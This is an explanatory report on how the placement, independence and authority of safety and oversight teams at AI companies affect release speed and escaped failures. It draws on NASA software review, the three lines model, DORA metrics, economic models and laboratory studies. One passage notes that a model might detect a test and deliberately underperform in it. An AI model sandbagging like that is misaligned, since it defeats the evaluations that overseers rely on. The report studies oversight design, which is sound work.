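# How the structure of AI safety and oversight teams affects development speed and failure rates

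## The question, the structures compared and the outcomes measured

AI companies employ safety teams to look for harmful behaviour in their models and to measure or reduce it. In July 2026 OpenAI placed its safety teams under a new vice-president of research and safety (Stan, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, 2026). Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Zeff of Wired that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

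Every AI company decides, in some form, where to place its safety staff and how much authority to give them. It can put them in the development team, alongside people who train models or build products from them and whose managers judge them mainly on capability and delivery. It can give safety staff their own managers, or the power to stop a release. Companies face the same choice with oversight teams, meaning the reviewers, risk officers and internal auditors who check other people's work and report on it.

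Do companies develop AI models faster or slower when developers work closely with the people who check them than when the two groups have an adversarial relationship? Do more faults reach the public under one arrangement than under the other? Engineers and regulators in spaceflight, defence and banking have argued over these questions for decades. Most of the evidence comes from those fields and from ordinary software, and little from AI companies.

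### What "close" and "adversarial" run together

Both words cover several features that can vary separately. *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), by a committee of the US National Research Council, began to separate them. The committee was studying independent verification and validation, in which people other than the developers check whether software matches its specification and does what its users need. It called independence the most misunderstood part of the practice and distinguished three aspects of it.

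Technical independence means that the reviewers form their own view of the problem and did not build the software. Ideally they also use their own test tools, since a shared tool can hide the same error from both developers and reviewers. Managerial independence means that an organisation outside the development project runs the review, and that the reviewers choose what to test, how, when, and which problems to pursue. Financial independence means that an outside organisation also controls the review budget, so nobody on the project can divert it when money runs short.

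The safety and quality office at NASA's Johnson Space Center passed one of these tests and failed another. It reported to the director of the centre and not to the Shuttle program, but part of its money for this work came from the program. The organisation chart alone would have made the office look independent, but its funding gave reason to doubt that.

Control over reviewers' pay belongs in the same category as control over their budget. If the head of a product group decides a reviewer's bonus and promotion, a separate reporting line protects the reviewer less than it seems to.

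Access to information is a separate matter. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) cites a warning from research on risk management that risk staff may not realise they see only what the business side chooses to show them. In an AI company, access also means computing power, because a team without it cannot run its own tests on a large model. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that makers of the most advanced models can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act, accordingly says that people who manage risk should have computing resources as well as staff, money and information.

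Teams also differ in how much daily contact reviewers have with developers, which a company can increase without changing anyone's reporting line. US Air Force officials told the National Research Council's committee that the further reviewers were from day-to-day development, the longer their findings took to get back to the developers. This is plausible, but it is practitioners' experience relayed from a presentation, and the committee gave no measurements.

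Blocking authority is the formal power to stop or delay a training run, internal use of a model, or a release. A product manager who must approve a launch has this power without being independent. Internal auditors are independent but lack it, because the rules of their profession bar them from making management decisions.

The last feature is whether the company rewards reviewers for finding fault. Here, "adversarial" describes a reviewer whose task is to find fault and who is rewarded for doing so. This is different from hostility, meaning bad personal relations, and a company can have either without the other.

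A review team can be independent of the developers and still be on good terms with them. For its Trident submarine program, the US Navy had one naval laboratory write the software and another check it, with separate management, funding and technical work. The National Research Council presented this as the classical form of independent review, and added that such reviewers and developers typically build a close working relationship, so that findings get back into development quickly. Conversely, a tester who reports to the head of a product, sits among its programmers and takes the blame for every missed deadline is embedded, but may be on terrible terms with the whole team.

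Moving a safety team usually changes who its boss is, who sets its pay, whom it talks to at lunch and what it hears about early. If failures fall after a reorganisation, comparing the company before and after is not enough to tell which of those changes was responsible. Comparisons between companies have the same problem.

### Four common arrangements

Embedded specialists work inside the development team and report to its managers. For example, a safety researcher might join the group training a model and report to that group's head. The National Research Council described embedded software reviewers who used the developers' checklists and attended the same inspections. They gave feedback quickly, but any independence they had depended on their own diligence and integrity, and the committee thought they risked unknowingly approving a faulty group decision.

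A central safety team serves many product groups from one place in the company. OpenAI's safety systems group is an example. According to Stan, under its former head it worked on both model alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities. The July 2026 change gave the group a different boss but did not dissolve it, so a company can put a central team inside research or outside it. Central teams know the systems well, so they spend less time learning them. They also share an employer and a culture with the developers, and the National Research Council worried that this leads both sides to overlook the same things and that peer pressure delays bad news.

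Some companies add a separate review body, typically a committee, that examines proposed releases. In the strong form of this structure, nothing ships until the body approves. For example, several NASA organisations had to review and approve changes to the Shuttle's flight software. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, and Obsolete's *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* quotes a company spokesperson who described an earlier restructuring that put all safety governance under it. Having such a committee does not necessarily mean that it can block a release. If executives may release a model over its objection, its role is advisory, even if its members are senior.

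Outside reviewers work for another organisation. Schuett notes that OpenAI asked external experts to look for ways to misuse DALL·E 2, an image generator, before releasing it. He also lists drawbacks: outsiders may lack context, companies may not want to show them sensitive work, and an audit usually covers a single point in time. Working for a different employer does not guarantee independence. Two contractors, Intermetrics and Smith Advanced Technology, checked Shuttle software that other firms had written, but they reported to NASA at the same level as those firms, and the National Research Council classed this as a reduced form of independence. The European Commission's code is stricter and requires an "independent external" party to have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company.

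Large projects mix these arrangements. The Shuttle program had review teams inside the firms that wrote the software, the two outside contractors, and astronauts who took part in the evaluation.

### The three lines model

Banks and many other companies describe such mixtures with the three lines model, formerly the "three lines of defense". The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, published the current version on 8 July 2026, according to the IIA's *Statements of Position* (2026). The lines are these, in the summary that Mims (2026) gives in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*:

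- The first line is the managers and operational staff who run an activity and own the risks that come with it.
- The second line is specialists in risk, who advise the first line, monitor it and challenge it.
- The third line is internal audit, which examines how well the whole arrangement works and reports to the board.

Schuett divided the staff of an AI company into three lines. Researchers, engineers and product managers form the first, up to the chief technology or chief scientific officer. Risk management and compliance staff form the second, but only as long as they support and question decisions without making them. The third is an internal audit team, which gives the board information independent of the executives. Research laboratories usually had no internal audit team when he wrote.

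Safety teams fit this scheme awkwardly. A researcher who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests is managing a product risk, which is first-line work. A colleague who tests whether the refusals hold, and questions the launch date when they do not, is doing second-line work, and the two may work side by side under the same manager. Schuett observed that technical safety teams rarely thought of themselves as responsible for risk management, and he leaned against making them the second line. The European Commission's code has a firmer boundary. It presumes that a large company complies on this point if, among other things, the executive who monitors its risk management is not also responsible for research or product development. On a plain reading, a vice-president of research and safety could not be that executive, though the company could give the monitoring job to somebody else.

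The Chartered IIA's *Explained*, a guide to the 2020 version of the model, says that the model concerns roles more than structure and that some organisations may blend the first two lines. Knowing that a company follows the model therefore tells us little about daily contact, pay or who can stop a launch. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of respondents said their organisation followed the model, but Schuett, who cites the survey, could find no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. He offers some reasons, which he admits are speculative, including that a randomised trial on the structure of whole organisations isn't feasible and that every company implements the model differently.

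### Measuring speed and failure

Software engineering has the best-developed measures. *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics* (Harvey, 2026) sets out the measures used by DORA, a research programme that has studied software delivery for more than a decade.

Lead time is the time from when a programmer commits a finished change to when it is in use. Change failure rate is the share of released changes that cause a fault needing repair or reversal. Recovery time is how long a company takes to restore service after a failed release. DORA narrowed this definition in 2023 because the older one also included failures not caused by software changes, such as data-centre outages.

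None of these captures the severity of a failure. A misaligned button and a leak of medical records each count as one failed change.

Escaped defects are faults that no check catches before release. They overlap with failed changes, but many cause no failure for a long time. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, reviewers with new tools and fresh perspectives found problems on the Shuttle and the International Space Station well into operations, after some of the agency's best engineers had worked on the systems. Those faults did not appear in any failure count until someone found them.

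The number of faults a review team reports is a weak measure of the team because usually nobody knows how many faults the product had. Reporting forty faults is excellent work if there were fifty, but poor work if there were four hundred.

The choice of measure can also determine whether stricter review appears to work. Suppose stricter review cuts a company's releases from 200 a year to 100 and its failures from 10 to 5. The public encounters half as many failures but also receives half as many improvements, and the change failure rate stays at 5%.

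Lead time is harder to define for an AI model than for a software change, which has an obvious starting point in the commit. A model comes out of a long training run, and a bad safety result can send it back for more training. Measuring lead time from the end of training would miss any time that safety staff saved by spotting a problem during the run, which is where embedded staff ought to have their advantage.

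### Why AI failures are harder to count

When a website goes down, monitoring systems record the time, engineers agree that it happened, and they can often find the change responsible. When a model behaves harmfully, there may be no clear start, no agreement that anything went wrong and no identifiable cause. For example, a chatbot might become slightly more inclined with each update to agree with whatever its users believe, without any single release breaking anything. Some users like the change, and staff may disagree in good faith over whether it is a fault. People who took bad advice from the chatbot may never learn that the advice was bad.

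It is also hard to establish what caused an incident. The European Commission's code covers incidents that a model led to "directly or indirectly", and expects companies to trace the chain of events, including the inputs to the model and any safeguards that failed. According to the code, this is difficult after the fact because relevant information is often dispersed, and may be lost, overwritten or in fragments by the time a company learns of a serious incident. Companies are therefore expected to begin keeping records beforehand. The code also covers the possibility that a model will detect a test and deliberately underperform in it, a fault that the checks meant to count faults would miss.

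The code's reporting deadlines give a rough ordering of severity. A company has two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. The deadlines reflect urgency more than harm (a death gets more time than a breach), but two companies could use them to sort incidents into the same categories. The code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses are useful here because serious incidents may be too rare to compare.

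Recorded failures are also hard to compare across structures because the safety teams being compared are often the ones that find the failures. A well-placed team with good access will notice more harmful behaviour, so the company's recorded failures may rise even as its real ones fall. A weak team records few failures because it misses them. Raw incident counts could therefore make the better structure look worse, unless somebody outside the team also measures what it missed.

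### Four rival expectations

One expectation is that having safety staff work closely with developers makes the work both faster and safer. This was Chen's case for the OpenAI reorganisation. In the memo that Zeff saw, he wrote that faster training and shorter release cycles had left the company with "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. Safety staff who join early can change a design while it is still easy to change, and developers don't have to wait for a separate team's report. DORA's 2015 finding that the best software organisations were both faster and more stable loosely fits this view. It suggests that speed need not reduce safety, but it does not show that closeness is the reason.

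Others expect that separating reviewers from builders catches more errors but slows development. Reviewers who did not build a system do not share its builders' assumptions, and the National Research Council considered that fresh viewpoint critical for finding subtle errors in requirements, design and code. Air Force officials told the council that independent reviewers had found errors that would otherwise have gone unnoticed, and they also described the delay. On this view, a company has to decide how much development time to give up for safety.

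NASA's *IV&V Overview* is more optimistic about separation. It claims that independent review finds high-risk errors early, which spares developers rework and so reduces total cost. Developers who learn of a serious flaw early can design a proper solution instead of a makeshift one. NASA is describing the benefits of its own program and gives no figures. The disagreement with the previous view is partly about what period to measure. Review could lengthen the wait before each release but shorten the whole project, and a study that recorded only lead time would not capture the time saved.

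The remaining possibility is that structure matters little compared with leadership and incentives. Schuett suspects that how a company implements the three lines model matters more for reducing risk than whether it adopts the model, and he grants that able and willing people are necessary under any structure. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) notes that independence "does not mean complete isolation" and passes on a list of conditions for getting assurance teams to work together, which includes trust and visible commitment from executives. If this view is right, using an embedded team rather than a separate one makes little difference to whether a company's leaders hear bad news, because leaders who do not want to hear it will find a way around either.

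## Theory: how closeness and friction could change speed and failures

The rival expectations about closeness and separation rest on different guesses about the same few quantities. Suppose an AI model has N defects when its developers start checking it, and the developers catch a share d of them. Reviewers then see a share s of the system. Where they can see, they have a chance r of spotting a defect that the developers missed, and each finding has a chance a of leading to a fix before release. The number of escaped defects is then:

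Escaped defects = N × (1 − d) × (1 − s × r × a)

Because s, r and a multiply, a team that does well on two of them but badly on the third removes few defects. For example, reviewers who see everything and spot every defect remove none if nobody acts on what they find.

If N = 100 and d = 0.8, developers leave 20 defects for somebody else to find. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Review team | s | r | a | Share of the 20 removed | Escaped defects |
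|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0% | 20.0 |
| Embedded | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 21.6% | 15.7 |
| Hostile, without authority | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 9.6% | 18.1 |
| Independent, with access and authority | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 43.2% | 11.4 |

The embedded team sees most of the system and gets most of its findings fixed, but it shares many of the developers' assumptions and spots only 30% of what they missed. The hostile team is twice as good at spotting defects, but developers show it less than half of the system and ignore most of its findings. The independent team does best because, in this example, it has the strengths of both. It is unclear whether a real company can combine these strengths. If the independent team's access and influence each fell to 0.6, it would do exactly as well as the embedded team.

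### Adding time

Suppose a defect takes one engineer-day to fix before release and ten after, and the company eventually fixes every defect. With the embedded team, the company fixes 4.3 of the 20 defects before release and 15.7 after, which takes about 161 engineer-days. With the independent team, it fixes 8.6 before release and 11.4 after, which takes about 122. The independent team therefore saves time overall unless it causes more than about 39 engineer-days of extra waiting. Ten engineers sitting idle for four days would lose that much time, but engineers who had other work to do while they waited would not.

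The hostile team uses up about 183 engineer-days, excluding waiting time, so in this example it is both slower and less safe than the embedded team. Waiting can also create defects if developers respond to slow approval by putting more changes into each release.

The 39-day saving depends heavily on the assumption that late repair takes ten times as much work as early repair. If the ratio is k, the independent team saves 4.32 × (k − 1) engineer-days. At a ratio of 2 it saves about 4 days, which almost any delay would cancel. At a ratio of 100 it saves about 428.

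How much more a late repair costs than an early one must vary a lot with the fault and the system. Software engineers often repeat that it costs ten or a hundred times as much, but the evidence for any particular ratio is poor. *Risk Analysis Model Targets Anesthesia Incidents*, an article from the patient-safety foundation APSF, describes a study of offshore oil platforms which found that external design review can cut the probability of failure by 20%, at a hundredth of the cost of technical measures with the same benefit. That result comes from a risk model, and it compares review with stronger hardware rather than early repair with late repair.

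AI models could fall almost anywhere on the scale. Late repair is sometimes easy for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, because the company can correct it within hours by changing its instructions or adding a filter. If the company has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot take the model back (Schuett, 2023, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*), and later repairs do not reach the copies people already have.

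### What developers let reviewers see

Reviewers learn much of what they know from developers, who may prefer not to tell them everything. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a well-informed sender who advises a receiver on a decision that affects them both. When the two want different things, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. The receiver does better when their preferences are more similar, because the message then carries more information. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the original proof that the model has equilibria of this kind, but confirmed the theorem.

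For example, suppose a developer knows how risky a model is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. The reviewer cannot check the risk, and sets the strength of the safeguards to match their estimate of it. The developer wants safeguards that are weaker by a fixed amount b. If the developer named a number, the reviewer would expect it to be too low and adjust for that, so exact numbers are not credible. The developer can still credibly say "low" or "high", with a dividing line at some value c. The reviewer responds to "low" with safeguards of c/2 and to "high" with (1 + c)/2, the midpoints of the two ranges. The developer will report honestly only if they are indifferent between the two words when the risk is exactly c. Their preferred level at that point, c − b, must therefore be halfway between the reviewer's two responses, which gives c = 1/2 + 2b.

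With b = 0.1 the line falls at 0.7, so the developer says "low" about a model with a risk of 0.65. With b = 0.25 the line reaches 1, so the developer says "low" about everything and the reviewer learns nothing. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, people with the same interests can tell each other everything, while messages between people with directly opposed interests are worthless. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* offers some laboratory support for the prediction. It found that messages became less informative as preferences diverged.

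In this theory, conflict means that people want different outcomes, regardless of how well they get along. A reviewer who is on excellent terms with the developers is still in conflict with them if the reviewer's bonus depends on safety and theirs depends on the launch date. Developers might tell even a rude reviewer a great deal if they would all lose their jobs over the same accident.

The result also assumes that the reviewer has only the developer's word to go on. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this kind of model with one in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but cannot lie. Test logs and training records are closer to the verifiable kind. A reviewer who knows that a log exists can also draw conclusions from a refusal to hand it over. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003), in *Sequential Advocacy*, describe earlier work by Milgrom and Roberts that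 relies on this kind of inference, in which a sophisticated decision maker infers something from concealment, while an unsophisticated one learns only what somebody supplies. A company can therefore guard against a conflict of interest by giving reviewers their own access to records and computing power. This helps less with things that nobody wrote down, such as an engineer's private worry about a result.

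### Capture, and reasons to look for faults

Reviewers who see everything may still miss a problem or not mention it. Capture, in which reviewers come to share the interests or assumptions of those they review, lowers r.

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how capture can follow from an ordinary pay system. Firms want employees to work hard at gathering information, but often can't measure the quality of that work objectively. A supervisor therefore judges it, partly by whether it agrees with what the supervisor already believes. This rewards employees for guessing that belief and leaning towards it. For example, a safety tester whose bonus depends on the head of model training has an incentive to find roughly as many problems as the head expects. This can happen without corruption, because it results from the firm's attempt to reward effort. Prendergast concluded that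 a firm may do better to give up incentive pay so that its staff stay honest.

Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, disputed that a firm has to choose between an employee's hard work and truthful reporting. They showed that a well-designed contract can get both. Capture therefore looks avoidable in principle, but an AI company would have to write and enforce such a contract for work whose quality is hard to judge.

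Shared beliefs can do the same damage without any boss to please. Bénabou's *Groupthink* models people who would rather not think about bad news. In the model, denial spreads when it harms other people. If my colleagues ignore a fault, my prospects get worse, so the truth becomes more painful and I have more reason to avoid it too. A safety researcher who has the same deadline, equity and social life as the team is exposed to this in a way that a researcher elsewhere is not.

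Closeness can also make even a completely candid reviewer less useful. Park and Squintani (2024) analysed a leader choosing between two advisers. One wants nearly the same outcome as the leader, but has only rough evidence or repeats much of what the leader already knows. The other's goals are further from the leader's, but this adviser's evidence is sharper or comes from a separate source. Neither is always the better choice. In the escaped-defect formula, only defects that the developers missed count towards r, so a reviewer who finds mostly the same defects as the developers adds little, however skilled.

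These arguments favour reviewers who disagree with developers, but Crawford and Sobel's result implies that disagreement can also reduce how much reviewers communicate. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) models both effects. Advisers who disagree with the decision maker have more reason to collect evidence, because they expect it to change the decision maker's mind, but they also have more reason to hold back evidence that contradicts their view. Che and Kartik found that a decision maker with a wide choice of advisers should pick one who disagrees to some extent. This seems about right for a safety team, although the model does not show how much disagreement is enough.

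Another way to strengthen the incentive to search is to give people opposite jobs. Beniers and colleagues summarise an argument by Dewatripont and Tirole, which starts from the fact that it is easier to reward people for the decision that follows from their work than for the quality of their information. Suppose a company asks one analyst to look for reasons both to restrict a model and to release it more widely, and pays the analyst only if its original plan changes. Once the analyst has found a good reason to restrict the model, finding an equally good reason to release it would leave the plan unchanged and lose the analyst the payment, so it is better to stop searching. The company can avoid this problem by splitting the job between two advocates, one for each side.

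Beniers and colleagues extended the argument to include the timing of the searches. If both advocates search at once, an early discovery by one can make further effort by the other pointless, unless the company also pays them when nothing changes. Those payments bring the advocates' pay above the cost of their effort. In the model, if each side has a 50% chance of having evidence to find, and each round of searching has a 50% chance of finding it, each advocate's expected pay exceeds the cost of their effort by 4.25 times the cost of one round. If the advocates take turns, the company can set the second advocate's reward after seeing what the first one found, and the excess disappears. However, taking turns slows the decision or leaves less time for each search.

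A safety review that begins after development has finished has this sequential form. The theory gives a reason for this order besides tradition, but the reason is the cost of motivating people, so it matters little to a company that would willingly pay its reviewers more to save a month.

### Why adding checkers can backfire

If one review team catches 60% of what developers missed, a second team of the same quality should raise this to 84%, since only 16% (40% of 40%) would get past both. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued that such calculations can mislead, because backups may fail for the same reason as the thing they back up, people who believe they are protected may take more risks, and each checker may relax knowing that somebody else is also checking. Psychologists have studied this last effect, called diffusion of responsibility, in experiments. *Beyond Normal Accidents and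 High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) places Sagan in the school of normal accident theory, which holds that accidents are to be expected in complex, tightly connected systems.

If two teams relax because each relies on the other, their individual catch rates would have to fall a long way, from 60% of the missed defects to about 37%, before together they did no better than one careful team. The benefit of a second team is easier to lose if the teams share a blind spot, since a fault that neither would recognise gets past both however hard they work.

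Developers can relax as well, which changes d. In the first example, the independent team left 11.4 escaped defects, assuming developers still caught 80%. If developers caught only 72% because they trusted the reviewers to find the rest, as many defects would escape as with the embedded team. At 65%, as many would escape as with no reviewers at all. A modest change in developers' care can therefore outweigh a large difference between review teams, so comparing structures requires measuring what developers catch as well.

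Having several teams also makes silence harder to interpret. In their work on lobbying, Lefebvre and Martimort argue that interest groups divide subjects among themselves because of what a decision maker believes when no information arrives. A board that hears nothing from three overlapping safety teams has a similar problem, because each team may have left the matter to the others.

### Getting leaders to act on findings

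The remaining term, a, depends on the people who decide. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005) considered a decision maker who needs others to carry out the decision. They concluded that some disagreement in the chain of command can make the decision maker pay more attention to evidence.

Suppose a head of research can order one of two plans. At first, each is equally likely to be the right one, but the head would gain twice as much from success with the first plan. A plan succeeds only if it is the right one and staff put full effort into it, which they do 90% of the time for a plan they like and 30% of the time for one they dislike. Test results, which are right 80% of the time, now favour the second plan.

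If all the staff share the head's preference for the first plan, ordering it is worth 0.2 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.36 to the head and ordering the second is worth 0.8 × 0.3 × 1 = 0.24, so the head ignores the evidence and orders the first. If half of the staff prefer each plan, effort averages 60% either way, so the first plan is worth 0.24 and the second 0.48. The head then follows the evidence and orders the second, because only half the staff would now work hard to make the first plan succeed.

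Disagreement has a downside here too, since some staff always dislike what they have to do. The company succeeds 45% of the time with like-minded staff and 48% of the time with mixed staff. If the test results were right only 70% of the time, mixed staff would lower the success rate to 42%. These figures are again invented, and they assume constant effort for simplicity. In the full model, staff also work harder when they believe an order reflects evidence. Landier and colleagues therefore concluded that dissent is most useful when the decision maker knows much more than the staff about which project is right.

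This seems to contradict Sobel and Crawford, for whom disagreement makes communication worse. Landier and colleagues attribute the difference from such models to the division of labour. Two people who only fight over a choice each have reason to mislead the other, but when one chooses and the other does the work, the person choosing needs the other's cooperation and so has to be believable. Their argument therefore applies best to safety staff who build safeguards or train models, whose lack of enthusiasm would hurt a launch. It applies less to reviewers who only write reports, because the launch does not depend on their enthusiasm in the same way. The evidence for the model is indirect. In a companion paper, Landier and colleagues found that companies whose top executives had been appointed before the chief executive performed better, but they say this does not test the theory.

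Blocking authority is a more direct way to raise a, but Che and Kartik found that handing the decision to the adviser can discourage effort. A reviewer who can refuse a release has less need to gather evidence to persuade others. In the first example, suppose full blocking authority raised the independent team's a from 0.8 to 1. The company would still be worse off if the team's r fell from 0.6 to below 0.48. Requiring reviewers to give their evidence when they block a release should reduce this problem.

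### A simulation of NASA's independent technical authority

In all of these models, the company chooses a structure once, but real review teams gain and lose influence over the years. In *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005) simulated such changes for NASA's Independent Technical Authority. NASA introduced the authority after the inquiry into the loss of the shuttle Columbia. Senior engineers called technical warrant holders made safety-related technical decisions, and their separate management chain and budget shielded them from the Shuttle program's schedule and cost pressures.

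The simulation tracked how quantities such as workload, staffing and risk affected one another from month to month. It had nine connected parts: risk, the allocation of safety resources, safety knowledge and staffing, the ageing of the shuttles, the launch rate, the quality of safety work, learning from incidents, management's perception of success, and the authority itself. For example, successful launches raised expectations, which increased pressure to launch more often. They also made safety look like a solved problem, so money moved elsewhere. Accidents usually took years to follow, so the cuts seemed harmless in the meantime.

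The team ran the simulation 200 times and varied the settings for the authority by up to 30% in either direction. Two patterns emerged.

In more than 75% of runs, the authority quickly became effective and credible, and risk stayed low for a long time. Complacency then slowly set in, and safety analyses got somewhat worse before levelling off. In the remaining runs, the authority rose and then collapsed because it lacked some combination of resources, support and staff. Accidents became frequent, and management responded with more money for safety analysis, but by then the warrant holders had lost too much credibility to use it. Overwhelmed safety staff issued many waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement.

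Heavy workload was one cause of collapse. At first, staff handled a rise in incidents by investigating faster. Beyond a certain point they cut corners, their fixes worked less well, and more incidents followed. The same could happen to an AI safety team that has to test more and more models without adding staff, and a formal right to block releases would not prevent it. Dulac and colleagues suggested spreading technical decisions among more people to avoid the bottleneck.

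They also found a weakness in the authority's independence. The warrant holders had independent managers and budgets, but they based decisions on information from people who did not. Some of these people were "trusted agents", engineers who worked for the warrant holders and the Shuttle projects at the same time and lacked the same protection from project pressures. Others were employees outside the authority, who did much of the safety analysis.

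Waivers were a poor early warning because they accumulated only once risk was already rising fast. The number of incidents under investigation changed sooner. Another promising early indicator was whether the authority could keep recruiting the best engineers, since employees know which assignments are prestigious.

In the simulation, strong review also allowed more launches in the long run by preventing accidents. When the authority succeeded, the shuttles ended up with more wear because they had flown more often, especially in the second half of the program's life. But Dulac and colleagues listed reviewing too slowly or too cautiously among the basic risks of the arrangement, along with approving unsafe decisions and making good decisions that had no effect.

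The simulation is best used as an account of how a review body might decay. Its relationships came from Leveson's long experience with NASA, interviews with current and former staff, books, accident reports and the agency's plan for the authority. The team checked that each part behaved sensibly, but reported no test of the predictions against later launches or accidents. An earlier version assumed the authority would bring better reporting, better reviews and more power for safety staff, and then found that risk could fall. In the formula, that amounts to raising s, r and a and observing that fewer defects escape. The 75% is the share of computer runs under chosen settings, not the probability that such an authority would work. The serious accident in the successful case came at around month 850, or 71 years in, while the Shuttle flew for only 30. NASA's authority program also paid for part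 of the research.

### Internal audit at AI companies

Schuett's proposal for frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, partly addresses the problem of unreliable information. Non-executive board members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them. A chief risk officer can tell the board how large a risk is, and the head of internal audit can tell it how far to trust that report. Internal auditors would normally check whether the people and procedures that search a model for defects are working, rather than search for defects themselves, so they would affect s, r and a indirectly.

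According to Schuett, the people who develop a model often also test it during training, and may play down worrying results because they want to launch. Auditors could sit in on discussions of the results, challenge biased readings, and look at how the company decides which tests to run and whether the results predict behaviour outside the laboratory. Some companies have also promised to pause development if their safety measures are inadequate for what a model can do. A pause would be extremely expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to decide that the measures are adequate. Schuett suggests that auditors could check by attending meetings, interviewing people and reading documents.

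He also suggests that auditors could receive reports from whistleblowers. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous, and whose manager threatens to fire them, could report it to someone outside the management chain without taking sensitive information outside the company. This would raise s by giving reviewers information that isn't in any log.

Schuett concedes three drawbacks. The first is that internal audits add friction. Executives and researchers may find auditors distracting and bureaucratic, or oppose them because they fear what an audit will find. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revisions before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws in the methods, and that repeating the work could have taken further weeks or months. He argues that such a delay might still benefit the company, since Alphabet lost $100 billion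 in market value after Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The example shows that a bad launch can cost far more than repairs, but not that internal auditors would have prevented the mistakes.

The second drawback is capture. Auditors who formally report to the board may still give way to informal pressure from executives, and Schuett thinks every audit team constantly struggles to stay independent. He recommends outside auditors and testers as an additional check. The third drawback is that the benefits depend on able and willing people, and few people know both auditing and AI. Companies could train auditors in AI or AI governance specialists in auditing, and he favours a mixture of the two.

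Schuett judges that the benefits outweigh these costs, but he does not estimate either. He cites studies from other industries that link internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. AI companies seemed to have no internal audit teams yet, so there were no effects to measure there.

In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) set out what such a team might do and how much it would interrupt development. They classified audits by what each one examines, and the ratings below are their judgements.

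| What auditors examine | How fast the findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model: dangerous abilities, reliability of safeguards | Fast | High | High |
| Surrounding systems: access controls, monitoring, incident response | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance: who decides, who can object, how concerns reach the board | Slowly | Low | Low |
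| All of these together | Slowly | High | Medium |

Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous behaviour, but they can delay a release and may require staff to repeat tests. Governance audits cause hardly any delay but could miss a dangerous model at a company whose paperwork is in order. Gomez and colleagues note that many developers already have outsiders test their models before release, so a model audit might add less disruption than its rating suggests. Combining audits at different levels lets a company schedule the work around its most urgent releases.

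Audits are hard to time because AI companies change so quickly. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days. At that rate, an annual audit would examine the company about once every three releases. More frequent audits would keep up better but take more of developers' and safety staff's time. The proposal is to audit different things at different intervals, which fits the table, since a company's governance changes less often than its models.

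The company also has to choose auditors and decide what to show them. Auditors give better assurance if they can examine code, logs and test results, but every additional person with access increases the risk of a leak. An outside firm looks more independent, which may also make a company reluctant to show it everything. Gomez and colleagues favour having a head of audit inside the company who brings in outside specialists, and restricting the most sensitive material to fewer people.

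## Laboratory experiments on critics and reviewers, with people and with AI agents

A company cannot easily review the same release in two ways and compare the results. Laboratory researchers can randomly assign groups to work with or without a critic, so a consistent difference between the groups probably comes from the critic. But the groups usually work on an invented problem for a short time, and nobody has to live with the decision.

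### Appointed critics

In the 1980s, management researchers compared three ways for a group to make a strategic decision. In a consensus group, members discuss the problem until they all accept one plan. In devil's advocacy, some members draw up a plan and others attack it, without having to propose an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, the critics present a rival plan built on opposite assumptions, and the group debates both.

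Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared all three in a laboratory study in 1986. Groups that used either form of conflict produced better recommendations and better assumptions than consensus groups. But members of the consensus groups were happier with the process, more willing to keep working together and more accepting of the group's decisions. Lower acceptance would be a problem for a safety team if it led developers to carry out the team's decisions half-heartedly.

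To find the reason, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's work with the average quality of its members' individual work. Groups that used devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups, which talked until everyone agreed, did not.

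Other experiments compared a critic with no challenge at all. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) reports that past research had shown both techniques beat approaches that rely on an expert and involve no conflict. *Task Versus Relationship Conflict, Team Performance, and Team Member Satisfaction* (De Dreu and Weingart, 2003) summarises Schwenk's 1990 pooled analysis of research on devil's advocacy, which found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not. This comparison is probably the more relevant one for an AI company, since the alternative to a critic is often a launch decision based on the developers' own account of their model.

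Students in strategy exercises may behave differently from people who work on strategy professionally, so Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, studied fast-advancing middle managers over a longer period. De Wit (2013), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, cites that experiment among the evidence that disagreement can stop a group from favouring whatever confirms its first opinion.

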